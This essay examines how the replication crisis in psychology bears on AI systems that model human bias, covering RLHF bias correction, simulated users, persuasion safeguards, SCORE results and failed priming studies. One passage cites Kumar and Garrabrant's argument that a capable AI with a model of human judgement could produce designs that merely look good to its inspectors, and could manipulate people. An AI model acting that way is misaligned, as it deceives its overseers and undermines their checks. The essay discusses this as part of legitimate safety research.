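# What the replication crisis means for AI systems built on models of human bias

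## What replication tests, and where AI systems use findings about bias

In the replication crisis, which began around 2011, researchers repeated other people's studies in psychology and neighbouring fields and found that many published results shrank or disappeared. This matters for artificial intelligence because some AI systems rely on psychology's findings about errors in human judgement. Developers use these findings to infer what people want, simulate human users, and protect people from manipulation.

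Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Their opening example is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read about Linda, who is 31 and outspoken, studied philosophy, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If a person comparing two chatbot answers prefers the one containing this mistake, ordinary training counts the preference as evidence of what people want. In this system, a second language model first estimates the probability that a bias explains the choice, and the higher the estimate,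 the less the choice counts.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that the method risks being paternalistic. They defend it by saying that they reinterpret people only where "long-running psychological experiments have shown that humans make less rational choices". For Linda, the defence hardly needs the experiments, because probability theory already shows that the popular answer is wrong. But in *Personalized Robo-Advising* (2019), a model of automated investment advice, a client who reports a stronger dislike of risk after a market fall may be exaggerating out of pessimism. Logic alone can't show that the client is mistaken, so only evidence about how people behave after losses could justify discounting the report. If that evidence is poor, the software overrides a sincere preference.

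### Effect sizes and selective publication

A cognitive bias is a systematic pattern in judgement or choice that departs from a stated standard of correct reasoning. To show that a bias exists, researchers usually need to measure an effect, such as a difference between the answers of people who read one wording of a question and those of people who read another. Cohen's d and the correlation r are two common measures of effect size. Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. For two groups of equal size, an r of 0.25 corresponds to a d of about 0.52, and an r of 0.10 to a d of about 0.20. At d = 0.52, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 64 times in 100. At d = 0.20 the figure is 56,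 and with no effect it is 50.

A direct replication repeats a study with the same method and new participants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* contrasts it with conceptual replication, in which researchers change important features of the study to see whether the underlying idea generalises. A conceptual replication may fail because of those changes, so direct replication is the better check on whether the first result was due to chance.

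Luck gets into the record largely through publication bias, the tendency for positive results to appear in print more often than null ones. "Positive" usually means statistically significant, meaning that a result at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Suppose the true effect of some wording is d = 0.20, and ten teams each test it on 50 people per group. Their results vary by chance: −0.10, 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50. The average of all ten matches the true effect of 0.20. But with groups of this size, a result is significant only at about 0.40 or above, so only two of the ten qualify. If journals publish only those two, the published average is 0.475, more than twice the true effect.

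A new team that trusts the inflated figure when planning a replication would recruit about 93 people per group and expect a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The actual chance is about 28%, because the true effect is only 0.20, so the team will probably report that it failed to replicate a real effect.

Averages can also hide heterogeneity, which is real variation in an effect across populations, materials or settings. An average d of 0.20 could mean an effect of 0.20 everywhere, or 0.50 in half of all settings and −0.10 in the other half. In the second case, a developer who corrects every user by the average would apply the wrong correction to all of them.

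### From the doubts of 2011 to SCORE

Pashler and Wagenmakers (2012), introducing a *Special Section on Replicability in Psychological Science*, traced the loss of confidence to a series of events in 2011. These included the exposure of the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel as a fraud and a paper by Daryl Bem, in a leading journal, reporting evidence that people can sense the future. Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012), in *Failing the Future*, repeated one of Bem's nine experiments three times, with 150 participants in all, and found no evidence of the effect. Four journals, including the one that had published Bem's paper, rejected the replications for lack of novelty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

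The main worry was that honest researchers could produce false findings. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed how in *False-Positive Psychology*. They had 20 undergraduates listen either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, and then asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for the age of the students' fathers, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. The result came from choices that researchers routinely made and seldom disclosed. In simulated data with no real effect, measuring two outcomes and reporting whichever gave a significant result raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Allowing three more choices (adding participants if the first analysis found nothing significant, controlling for gender or not, and dropping one of three conditions or not) raised it to 60.7%.

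In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published the first broad measurement of replication in psychology, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. The group repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals, using the original materials where it could get them. Of the original studies, 97 had reported positive results. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 should have reached significance again, but only 35 (36% of the 97) did. The average effect size (r) fell from 0.403 in the originals to 0.197 in the replications. In social psychology, 14 of 55 effects replicated, compared with half of those in cognitive psychology. The project classified every study as social or cognitive, so it gives no separate rate for research on judgement and decision-making, where most of the biases that AI developers cite originated.

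A larger and broader test followed in April 2026. It came from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) reported on attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Of these claims, 55.1% replicated by the usual test, which requires a significant result in the original direction. When each paper counted once, however many of its claims were tested, the rate was 49.3%. For the 58 psychology papers, it was 49.0%. The median effect size (r) was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

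Some shrinkage was bound to happen because the teams repeated only positive results, and results picked for being positive contain more chance overestimates than underestimates. A failed replication in this project also does not mean that the effect is zero. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but a study with 545 participants, the median size, has only about a 65% chance of detecting a true r of 0.10.

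Researchers can also check a finding by reanalysing the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises a companion SCORE study in which at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. About three-quarters of the reanalyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave an effect within 0.05 d of the published one. This is somewhat reassuring for a designer who needs to know only the direction of a bias, but not for one who needs its size for a formula.

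### Why success rates ran from 28.6% to 74.8%

Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions of a successful replication, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% of papers. The rates differ mostly because the definitions count different things as agreement. A hypothetical pair of studies set at the SCORE medians illustrates this. The original has r = 0.25 with 206 participants, and the replication has r = 0.10 with 545.

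| Definition of success | Papers that passed in SCORE | The imaginary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original and repeat, pooled, give a significant effect | 74.8% | passes |
| Repeat falls in the range expected from the sampling error of both studies | 51.2% | passes, barely |
| Repeat is significant in the original direction | 49.3% | passes |
| Repeat falls within the original's 95% confidence interval | 38.6% | fails |
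| Original falls within the repeat's 95% confidence interval | 28.6% | fails |

Pooling is generous because it counts the original positive result a second time, along with any publication bias that inflated it. The confidence-interval definitions are strict because a repeat fails them if it finds a real effect that is much smaller or much larger than the original. Some of the spread arises because several definitions need statistics that aren't available for every study, so the number of papers behind each rate varies from 108 to 164. Tyner and colleagues endorse no single definition, but they suggest that the interval-based ones suit cases where the precise size of an effect matters. It matters in many AI uses, since a system that corrects for a bias has to set the size of the correction.

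Whichever definition a developer prefers, the overall replication rate is weak evidence about any particular bias. SCORE drew its claims at random from papers published between 2009 and 2018, and the 2015 project used papers from 2008. The Linda problem dates from 1983 and Kahneman and Tversky's main paper on losses and gains from 1979, so neither project sampled the original reports. Feasibility also affected what the teams repeated. Psychology supplied 24% of the papers in SCORE's initial sample but 35% of the completed replications. Research on bias includes some findings that laboratories reproduce routinely and others that have since failed to replicate, several of them on social priming (the claimed influence of an incidental cue, such as words about old age, on later complex behaviour). One half is a reasonable starting guess for the chance that a psychological claim will replicate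 if nothing else is known about it, but a famous bias nearly always has its own record of replication attempts.

A single failed replication may be a false negative, or may reflect a difference in setting that nobody noticed. A successful replication shows that the result recurs, but it does not show that the original explanation is correct, because both studies can share the same flaw.

### Three uses in AI

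The oldest of the three uses is preference learning: inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Chatbot developers do this when they collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a reward model, a function that scores answers by how much people seem to want them. They cannot do it without a human model, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce their behaviour. The standard one is the Boltzmann-rational model:

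P(a chosen over b) = logistic(β(r(a) − r(b)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the values of the two options to the person, and the logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming one half. Under this formula, people tend to choose the option they value more, and they do so more reliably when the difference in value is larger. A higher rationality parameter β also makes their choices more reliable. If a is worth one unit more than b, a person with β = 1 picks a 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time. At β = 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual practice with pairwise comparisons in effect fixes β at 1.

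Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the Boltzmann model as the description of a person's choices that assumes only that the person does well enough on average without being perfect. The model leaves out systematic error. With any positive β, it predicts that people choose the better of two options more than half the time, so under the model the majority is always right. If 80% of raters prefer the mistaken answer about Linda, a reward model fitted to their choices will score the mistake higher, and adding raters will only increase the confidence of that estimate. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, find that a well-chosen β can still approximate many known biases, whereas *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for richer models of how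 people fall short.

Horter and colleagues keep the formula but let β vary from one comparison to the next. Their rule is β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where D is the estimated probability that a bias explains the choice, θ is the value of D at which the discount sets in, and k is how sharply it sets in. For example, with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and a choice with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Early in training, while the reward model scores the two answers in each comparison alike, the second choice has about one fifty-fifth as much influence as the first. The list of biases that the judging model looks for comes from psychology, but the researchers set the frequency of those biases themselves, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four in the main experiments.

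Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that a system cannot learn one simple kind of bias from a user's behaviour alone. For example, a user who repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail might misperceive half of all failures as successes. An option that succeeds 40% of the time will then seem to succeed 70% of the time. A user who perceives outcomes accurately, and whose option really does succeed 70% of the time, will behave identically for as long as anyone watches, provided both users start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. The proof covers distortions that stay fixed. In confirmation bias, the distortion depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose this bias by deliberately making an option fail, but they leave open whether watching would be enough. Where watching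 is not enough and experimenting on users is unacceptable, the system's assumption about bias has to come from outside the data, and published psychology is the obvious source.

The second use is in simulated users, which are language models that developers prompt or train to respond as a person would, so that they can try out a product or policy before real people encounter it. Developers can test how realistic a simulated user is by checking whether it shows human biases. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests language models on sixteen questions from the psychological literature, covering biases including loss aversion, confirmation bias and hyperbolic discounting (an outsized preference for immediate rewards). Several of the questions come from Kahneman and Tversky's papers of the 1970s and early 1980s. A model that gives the classic answer may have learned how people behave or how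 textbooks say they behave, because descriptions of these experiments are common in the text used to train language models. If the original study overstated its effect, a simulated user graded against that study will get a high score for exaggerating the effect too.

Persuasion safeguards, the third use, are rules, tests or interventions meant to prevent AI from manipulating people. The reasoning behind them has a precedent in privacy law. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) concerns advertising that firms target by tracking what people do online, and it bases part of its argument on two biases. Status quo bias is the tendency to stick with the default, so fewer people consent to tracking when they must actively agree than when silence counts as agreement. Present bias is the tendency to take an immediate benefit and disregard later costs, such as a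 loss of privacy. The paper argues that competition makes the problem worse, because firms whose rivals exploit these biases must do the same to stay in business. If the findings about these biases are uncertain, so is the benefit of a safeguard based on them. For example, if defaults affected people half as much as lawmakers assumed, a rule requiring active consent would still help, but it would protect fewer people than they expected.

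## Three views on what developers should do with these findings

Developers can respond to this mixed record in three ways. They can keep using findings about bias but first check which ones hold up. They can set the named biases aside and have the system learn from data how people behave. Or they can design the system so that a wrong model of people does little harm. Most of the researchers who made the main arguments for these options were addressing other problems, such as how to tell which bias a person is showing, but their arguments also apply to the replication crisis.

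### Use the findings, but vet them first

The case for using psychology is that the same behaviour can have more than one explanation. In *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, Steinhardt and Evans (2017) give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. Inverse reinforcement learning, a kind of preference learning that infers goals from actions, usually assumes that people choose well apart from random error. Under that assumption, the system becomes very confident after six days of watching Alice relax that she doesn't care about the paper. But she may care a great deal. Someone to whom tomorrow's effort feels half as unpleasant as today's will prefer to start tomorrow, and will make the same choice every day until the deadline. When Steinhardt and Evans allowed for this pattern, a form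 of hyperbolic discounting, the system never became confident that Alice didn't care.

Observing people for longer would not remove the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. They also showed that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem. A man who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or he may hate tea and choose the wrong drink every time. His orders fit both explanations, and we reject the second only because of what we already assume about people.

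In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2015) explains why this matters for AI meant to make better decisions than people do. A perfectly accurate model of someone's behaviour would let a system imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, the system also needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano calls this model of human error "the main affair".

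Psychology can supply such a model because it defines each bias against a standard of correct reasoning. Replication tests only how people behave, not whether that standard is correct. Even if researchers confirmed beyond doubt that people put off tedious work, deciding that Alice's real preference is to have the paper finished and not to relax would take a separate judgement.

Prior knowledge also helps only if it is true. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) proposed that researchers validate the studies behind it before anyone builds on them, because replication projects had found such low success rates. The paper concerns value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Sarma, Hay and Safron expected future systems to learn those values by observing people, and they argued that a system with good initial knowledge of them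 would need fewer examples and so do less harm while learning. They wanted to take that knowledge partly from neuropsychology, which relates psychological functions to the brain. They roughly divided human values into those shared with other mammals, human cognition, and the products of several thousand years of social and cultural evolution.

Not every study merits that effort, so Sarma and colleagues proposed looking for "linchpin results", findings whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of research. Anyone could suggest a study on an open, wiki-style site, and knowledgeable researchers would then debate the suggestions until they agreed on what to repeat. They might use the RAND Corporation's Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing how others answered. Sarma and colleagues thought that the Center for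 Open Science's projects in psychology and cancer biology had shown that such an effort needs only modest resources. For "linchpin" controversies, which are too broad for an experiment to settle, they suggested workshops, special issues of journals and faster exchanges between experts.

The proposal's first candidates for linchpins came from research on emotion. Some scientists hold that emotions come from evolved programmes that humans share with other animals, while others hold that people construct them largely through social inference. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who favours the social explanation, has questioned the reliability of the studies behind the evolutionary one. If she is right, the account of mammalian values is poorly supported, which makes those studies natural linchpins. The proposal named no finding about biased judgement or choice, so the biases that AI developers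 now cite would have had to come from the public's suggestions.

A year later, in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) called doubts about reproducibility a key obstacle to their approach. They had opened a project on the Open Science Framework, a public site for sharing research plans and data, and were collecting suggestions for studies to replicate. The project does not appear to have led to a published replication.

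Other groups have built some of the tools such an effort would need. FORRT, the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training, runs a public atlas that lists findings alongside attempts to repeat them, though some entries have no replication on record. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes choosing papers for replication partly by whether other critical research depends on them, which is close to the linchpin idea. But the proposal is for papers about AI safety, not the psychology that AI developers borrow.

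Current systems show little sign of the vetting step. Horter and colleagues covered 29 kinds of bias in their larger test, but their formula for discounting biased choices has no term for how well each bias has replicated. *CoBRA* (2025), a toolkit for giving simulated people a chosen degree of bias, relies on classic experiments that it describes as replicated over decades. Neither approach does what Sarma and colleagues had in mind, which was to test the findings that matter most for AI before using them. That testing would be the best version of this view, but it is still mostly a plan.

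### Learn from data how people behave

Checking that a bias replicates does not show whether a particular person is displaying it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) think that "it seems hopeless to know exactly which bias a person is displaying". They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes too late. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A system that knew only about hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again. The system could make this mistake even if both biases had excellent replication records.

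Their alternative is to have a neural network learn how people's goals lead to their actions. In one version, researchers first train the network to predict people's actions on tasks where the goal is already known. They then stop training it and move to tasks where the goal is unknown, searching for the goal under which the network would have predicted what the person did. If people regularly underestimate how long things take, the network can learn that pattern without anyone having identified it.

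The method still assumes that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and it needs either some tasks with known goals or a further assumption that people's choices are close to the best ones. In simulations with artificial decision-makers, learning the pattern of errors worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's approximate planning reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it.

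Much larger models of behaviour now exist. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the behaviour of participants outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. Its predictions also held for new cover stories, altered tasks and new domains.

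For a developer, this kind of test is more direct than looking up a replication record. The developer wants to know how the system's users will behave, and can find out by predicting new users' choices and counting the errors. The developer doesn't first have to decide whether loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is real or how large it is. If the users show it, a good enough model will learn it from their choices. The test only covers the kinds of choices in the data, though. Centaur's data came from experiments that psychologists had chosen to run, and success there does not guarantee good predictions about people who rate chatbot answers.

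A more serious difficulty is that a model can predict people well and still be wrong about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will be right on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal but has a few details wrong could easily score lower, so choosing the better predictor would mean choosing the wrong account of the person's values. The mistake would show only when a shortcut to the goal became available and the first model predicted that the person would ignore it.

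Some errors would never show up in a model's predictions. Steinhardt and Evans also describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations, but most people who know something about addiction would not want an AI assistant to keep offering him cigarettes.

Supporters of learning from behaviour have a partial answer, which is to give more weight to choices that people make after careful thought. This replaces a long list of named biases with one assumption, that people who have consulted experts or tried the options for a while are more likely to choose in line with their values. Steinhardt and Evans mention the idea but consider it hard to turn into a practical and safe method. The difficulty mostly disappears with simulated users, which are supposed to make the mistakes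 that people make.

### Make less depend on any model of people

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) write in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that "we will never have perfect models of human behavior". They are fairly optimistic about the consequences, because they find conditions under which a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. A more cautious designer could accept their premise and try to build a system that works tolerably even when those conditions fail.

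One way is to use several models of bias at once. For example, an investment client might report a stronger dislike of risk after a market fall. The right share of stocks might be 40% if the report is sincere and 60% if pessimism has exaggerated it. Software that commits to one explanation may be 20 percentage points off. Software that considers both equally likely could choose 50%, which is at most 10 points off, or wait a month and ask the client again.

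Asking again is a simple way to defer to the person. It fits a principle from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Sarma and colleagues' proposal, that a machine should start out uncertain about human values and may never become certain. When a user's answers are not enough, a system can sometimes learn more by testing the user than by watching them, as Biechy and colleagues found for confirmation bias.

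Developers can also measure outcomes. If they worry that a chatbot manipulates people, they can check whether conversations with it change what people believe or choose, instead of searching its messages for techniques that psychologists have named.

None of these measures removes the need for assumptions about people. Using several models helps only if one of them is roughly right. A client's answer may depend on how the software words the question. And someone has to decide which changes in belief count as harm, since good teaching also changes beliefs.

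In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant go further and call for more work on AI systems that do without human models altogether. Suppose a very capable system designs a transit network for a new city, and people inspect the design before approving it. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the system has no model of human judgement. Their approval is weaker evidence if the system has such a model, because it may have found a design that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They add that a system with an accurate model of people is already close to being able to manipulate them, because it can work out what mistakes they are likely to make.

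If that is right, a strong replication record also has a downside, because a more dependable bias would be more useful to a system that exploits people, whatever use the developer intended for the bias.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models is difficult. Someone would have to turn each task into a specification that doesn't rely on knowledge of people, and such specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Even a transit network has to suit its passengers. Human oversight adds to the difficulty, because a system that has to satisfy its overseers will tend to learn about them. Kumar and Garrabrant also expect systems trained on human text to be much more likely to develop a model of people than systems trained in an artificial environment. Today's chatbots have already had that training, so in practice their developers can choose only among the milder measures.

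### Combining the views

Those milder measures work well with both psychology and learning from data. The model that Steinhardt and Evans applied to Alice uses all three. The idea that she might be a hyperbolic discounter came from psychology, her behaviour determined how much weight that idea received, and the model kept the ordinary explanation in case the idea was wrong.

Shah and colleagues tested the alternative to named biases, but they also recommended a "middle ground" between learning from data and using what psychologists know. They accept that if researchers knew every bias in advance, it would be better to use that knowledge. Sarma and colleagues wanted psychology to provide only a starting point, which the system would refine by observing people. A replication record could help set that starting point. A bias that many teams have confirmed would begin with a high weight, and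 a contested one with a low weight that the system could soon revise based on its users' own behaviour.

Avoiding human models entirely is harder to place among the three views. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that designers should either model people very well or not at all, and should probably decide which early on.

### Where the views part

The choice between these approaches depends largely on five questions:

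- How reliable are the findings, and do they carry over to new people and tasks? Vetting is worth its cost only if enough biases survive it, and if a bias measured in one group is about the same size in the group that uses the system.
- Can anyone put a number on the doubt in advance? A system that keeps several models in play needs a sensible weight for each. The Center for Open Science (COS) is testing whether language models can predict the results of replications before anyone knows them, as COS's *From Open Science to AI* describes.
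- How much damage does an error do? If inferred preferences change only slightly when the human model is slightly wrong, rough findings may be good enough. If a small error can reverse the result, even a well-replicated finding needs a fallback.
- Do learned models and simulators escape the problem or inherit it? They don't need anyone to name a bias, but they may have learned from textbook accounts of the original studies, or from a selection of experiments that favours striking effects.
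- Does protecting people from manipulation require a theory of how manipulation works? A rule against particular techniques assumes that those techniques have an effect. A test of what happens to people's beliefs and choices can do without that assumption, but it may come too late for the people who have already used the system.

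## Effects that failed or shrank: priming, ego depletion and nudges

Social priming findings have the worst replication record of any that a developer might want to vet. If they held up, they would be among the most useful to anyone trying to influence people, because cues that people barely notice would greatly change their behaviour. Ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it, is still in dispute after four large tests. Nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, seem to work on average, but far less well than the published studies suggest.

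### Two kinds of priming

In semantic priming, people recognise a word faster after reading a related one. Someone who has just read "nurse" recognises "doctor" sooner than someone who has just read "cat". The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so activating one makes the other easier to reach. Psychologists have known about the effect since the 1970s, and it is well established. Social priming extends the idea to complex behaviour. For example, reading about old age might bring it to mind and so make people act old.

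The strong evidence for semantic priming gives little support to social priming, which is a large extension of it. Simons and Chabris (2023), in *Suspect primes*, point out that semantic priming weakens as the two meanings get further apart, and that it applies to words or images seen moments later. For social priming to work, words about age would have to bring age to mind, then slowness, and then change how someone walks later, in a different place.

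### The elderly-walking experiment

Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) gave 30 students at New York University what they called a test of language ability. Each student received 30 sets of five scrambled words and had to make a four-word sentence from each. One version included words that Americans associate with old age, such as "Florida", "bingo", "wrinkle" and "forgetful", but none that referred to slowness. The other version used neutral words. As each student left, an assistant pretending to wait for a professor used a hidden stopwatch to time the student's walk along 9.75 metres of corridor.

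Students who had read the old-age words took 8.28 seconds on average, and the others took 7.30. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 new students, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23. The effect size was d = 1.04 in the first experiment and d = 0.79 in the second. At d = 1.04, a random student from the old-age group would be slower than a random student from the other group about 77 times in 100. In a separate check with 19 students, only one noticed that the words were related to old age.

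Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 students in Brussels and replaced the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors. The students who read the old-age words walked slightly faster than the others (6.27 seconds against 6.39), the opposite of the predicted effect, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The Brussels team then tested whether experimenters' expectations could produce the effect. They recruited ten students as experimenters and told half of them that the old-age words would slow people down, and the other half that the words would speed people up. Each experimenter tested five participants and knew which of them had read the words. When experimenters expected slower walking, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for participants who had read the words and 6.52 for the rest. When they expected faster walking, the sensors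 recorded 6.07 and 6.01 seconds, which is no real difference. The experimenters also timed participants with stopwatches, and those times were skewed towards what they expected. In the group that expected faster walking, the stopwatch times were 5.80 seconds for participants who had read the words and 6.43 for the rest.

In this second experiment, participants walked more slowly only when the priming words and the experimenter's expectation both favored slow walking, so Doyen and colleagues thought that both contributed. The experiment had only 50 participants, too few to show much about the size of either influence.

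Bargh responded with an angry blog post, which he later took down. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) goes through his arguments. One was that neither the experimenter nor the person with the stopwatch had known which words a student had read. The 1996 paper supports him, describing an experimenter who packed the tests in advance and picked packets at random, a precaution the Brussels team had said was missing. The team also found that a glance at the test sheet was enough to reveal the condition. But even if the original study was properly blinded, that doesn't explain why a larger study with better timing found nothing. Bargh also suggested that Belgians might not associate old age with slowness. The Brussels team had at least surveyed 80 people about old age when adapting the words, whereas the 1996 study never measured whether its participants made the association.

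The dispute embarrassed Daniel Kahneman, who had featured the experiment in his 2011 bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and told readers that "disbelief is not an option". In 2012 he wrote to Bargh and other priming researchers to warn that he saw "a train wreck" coming and urge them to replicate one another's work. An experiment with only 400 participants would have had about a 98% chance of detecting the effect if its true size were d = 0.40. The researchers never organised such an experiment, and in 2017 Kahneman admitted that he had put too much trust in studies with very small samples.

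In August 2026 the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who runs Replication Index, assessed how strong the evidence for elderly priming was when Kahneman wrote. He pooled the 15 tests reported by 2012, from 12 studies in eight articles. Several had found little effect. In 1998 a Dutch team had obtained a d of 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant, but presented the study as a discovery about when priming reverses. After correcting for selective publication, Schimmack estimated an average d of 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.71. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting should fall, ran from −0.10 to 1.03.

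So even a replication large enough to eliminate chance could have found anything from no effect to one as big as Bargh's, which means the Brussels result did not contradict the earlier evidence. Bargh's two successes look lucky. With a true d of 0.42, a study of 30 people has about a 20% chance of a significant result, so two in a row would happen about 4% of the time. Schimmack's average may still be too high, because eight articles are very few for a bias correction and other researchers have since mentioned failures that they never published. A developer in 2012 would have seen what looked like a string of successes and had no sound basis for choosing any particular effect size.

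### Larger tests of social priming

In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people who spent a few minutes imagining life as a professor scored about 13 percentage points higher on a trivia quiz than people who imagined being a soccer hooligan. Dijksterhuis later helped write the protocol for a large replication, and while preparing it he and two colleagues reran the study twice. They found a difference of only 2 to 3 points, all of it among men.

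In *Registered Replication Report*, O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues (2018) then ran the protocol in 40 laboratories. The main analysis covers 4,493 participants from the 23 laboratories that recruited enough men and women. Those who imagined being professors answered 0.14 percentage points more questions correctly (95% confidence interval −0.71 to 1.00), or about one extra correct answer for every 24 people who took the 30-question quiz. The effect was close to zero for both men and women. It was very slightly negative when all 40 laboratories, with 6,454 participants, were included.

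Almost two-thirds of participants said there could be a link between the writing task and the quiz, and suspicion might have weakened the effect. Among the rest, the professor group scored about 2 points higher, a result that defenders of the effect can cite. But this subgroup analysis was exploratory, and in a similar analysis of all 40 laboratories the advantage fell to 1.24 points and was no longer significant. Dijksterhuis has since said that the finding "did not pass the test of time", according to Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* (2019).

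Later studies have also cast doubt on money priming. A 2006 study reported that subtle reminders of money made students work longer on a puzzle before asking for help. When a team led by Doug Rohrer repeated it with 180 students, neither a pile of play money nor sentences about money made any difference. A 2013 paper reported that seeing money makes people more supportive of the existing social system, with an effect size (d) of 0.80. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a list compiled by volunteers, gives an average of 0.01 for that outcome across preregistered experiments, in which researchers record their plans before they see the data. Eugene Caruso, who led the 2013 paper, now says that larger tests don't robustly support the effects.

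The study that supplied the method for much of this research has also failed to replicate. In 1979, people who unscrambled sentences about hostile acts then rated a character in a story as 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. Simons and Chabris report that the average increase was 0.08 points across 22 attempts to repeat the study, with more than 7,000 participants in total.

These could be unlucky choices, so it helps to look at every close replication that researchers can find. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 of them, covering 49 findings. The average d was 0.72 in the original studies and 0.14 in the replications. Most of what remained depended on who ran the study:

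| Who ran the replication | Number | Significant in the original direction | Average d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team including an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

Small samples do not easily explain why none of the 52 replications succeeded. If every effect were real but modest (d = 0.20), a replication with 126 participants, the median size, would have about a 20% chance of a significant result, so roughly ten of the 52 should have succeeded. If there were no effects, we would expect about one success by chance.

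The teams' results may differ because the original researchers know how to produce a delicate effect, or because they had more freedom to find one in their data. The second explanation fits the other figures better. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded. Successful replications had a median of 60 participants, compared with 132 for failed ones, although a real effect should be easier to detect in a larger study. Mac Giolla and colleagues also note that the independent teams included more than 160 researchers, so the necessary skill would have to be very rare.

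### The defenders' reply

Dolores Albarracín and Wenhao Dai argue that critics have judged a whole field by failures to replicate a few small studies. The findings chosen for replication were not a random sample, and sceptics may have picked the ones they found least believable. In a broad meta-analysis, Dai, Albarracín and colleagues (2023) found an average effect of roughly d = 0.4 and concluded that priming is real even after correcting for publication bias. An earlier meta-analysis from Albarracín's group pooled 352 results and found an average of about 0.35. It covered only primes directly linked to the behaviour, such as words about rudeness and rude conduct, and left out metaphorical ones, such as old age and slow walking. The effects were clearest when the prime related to a goal the person already had.

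Some priming claims are more plausible than the famous ones. The psychologist Esther Papies, for instance, finds that words such as "diet" on a menu lead people to choose healthier food, but only if they already care about eating healthily. Such a prime may work as an ordinary reminder.

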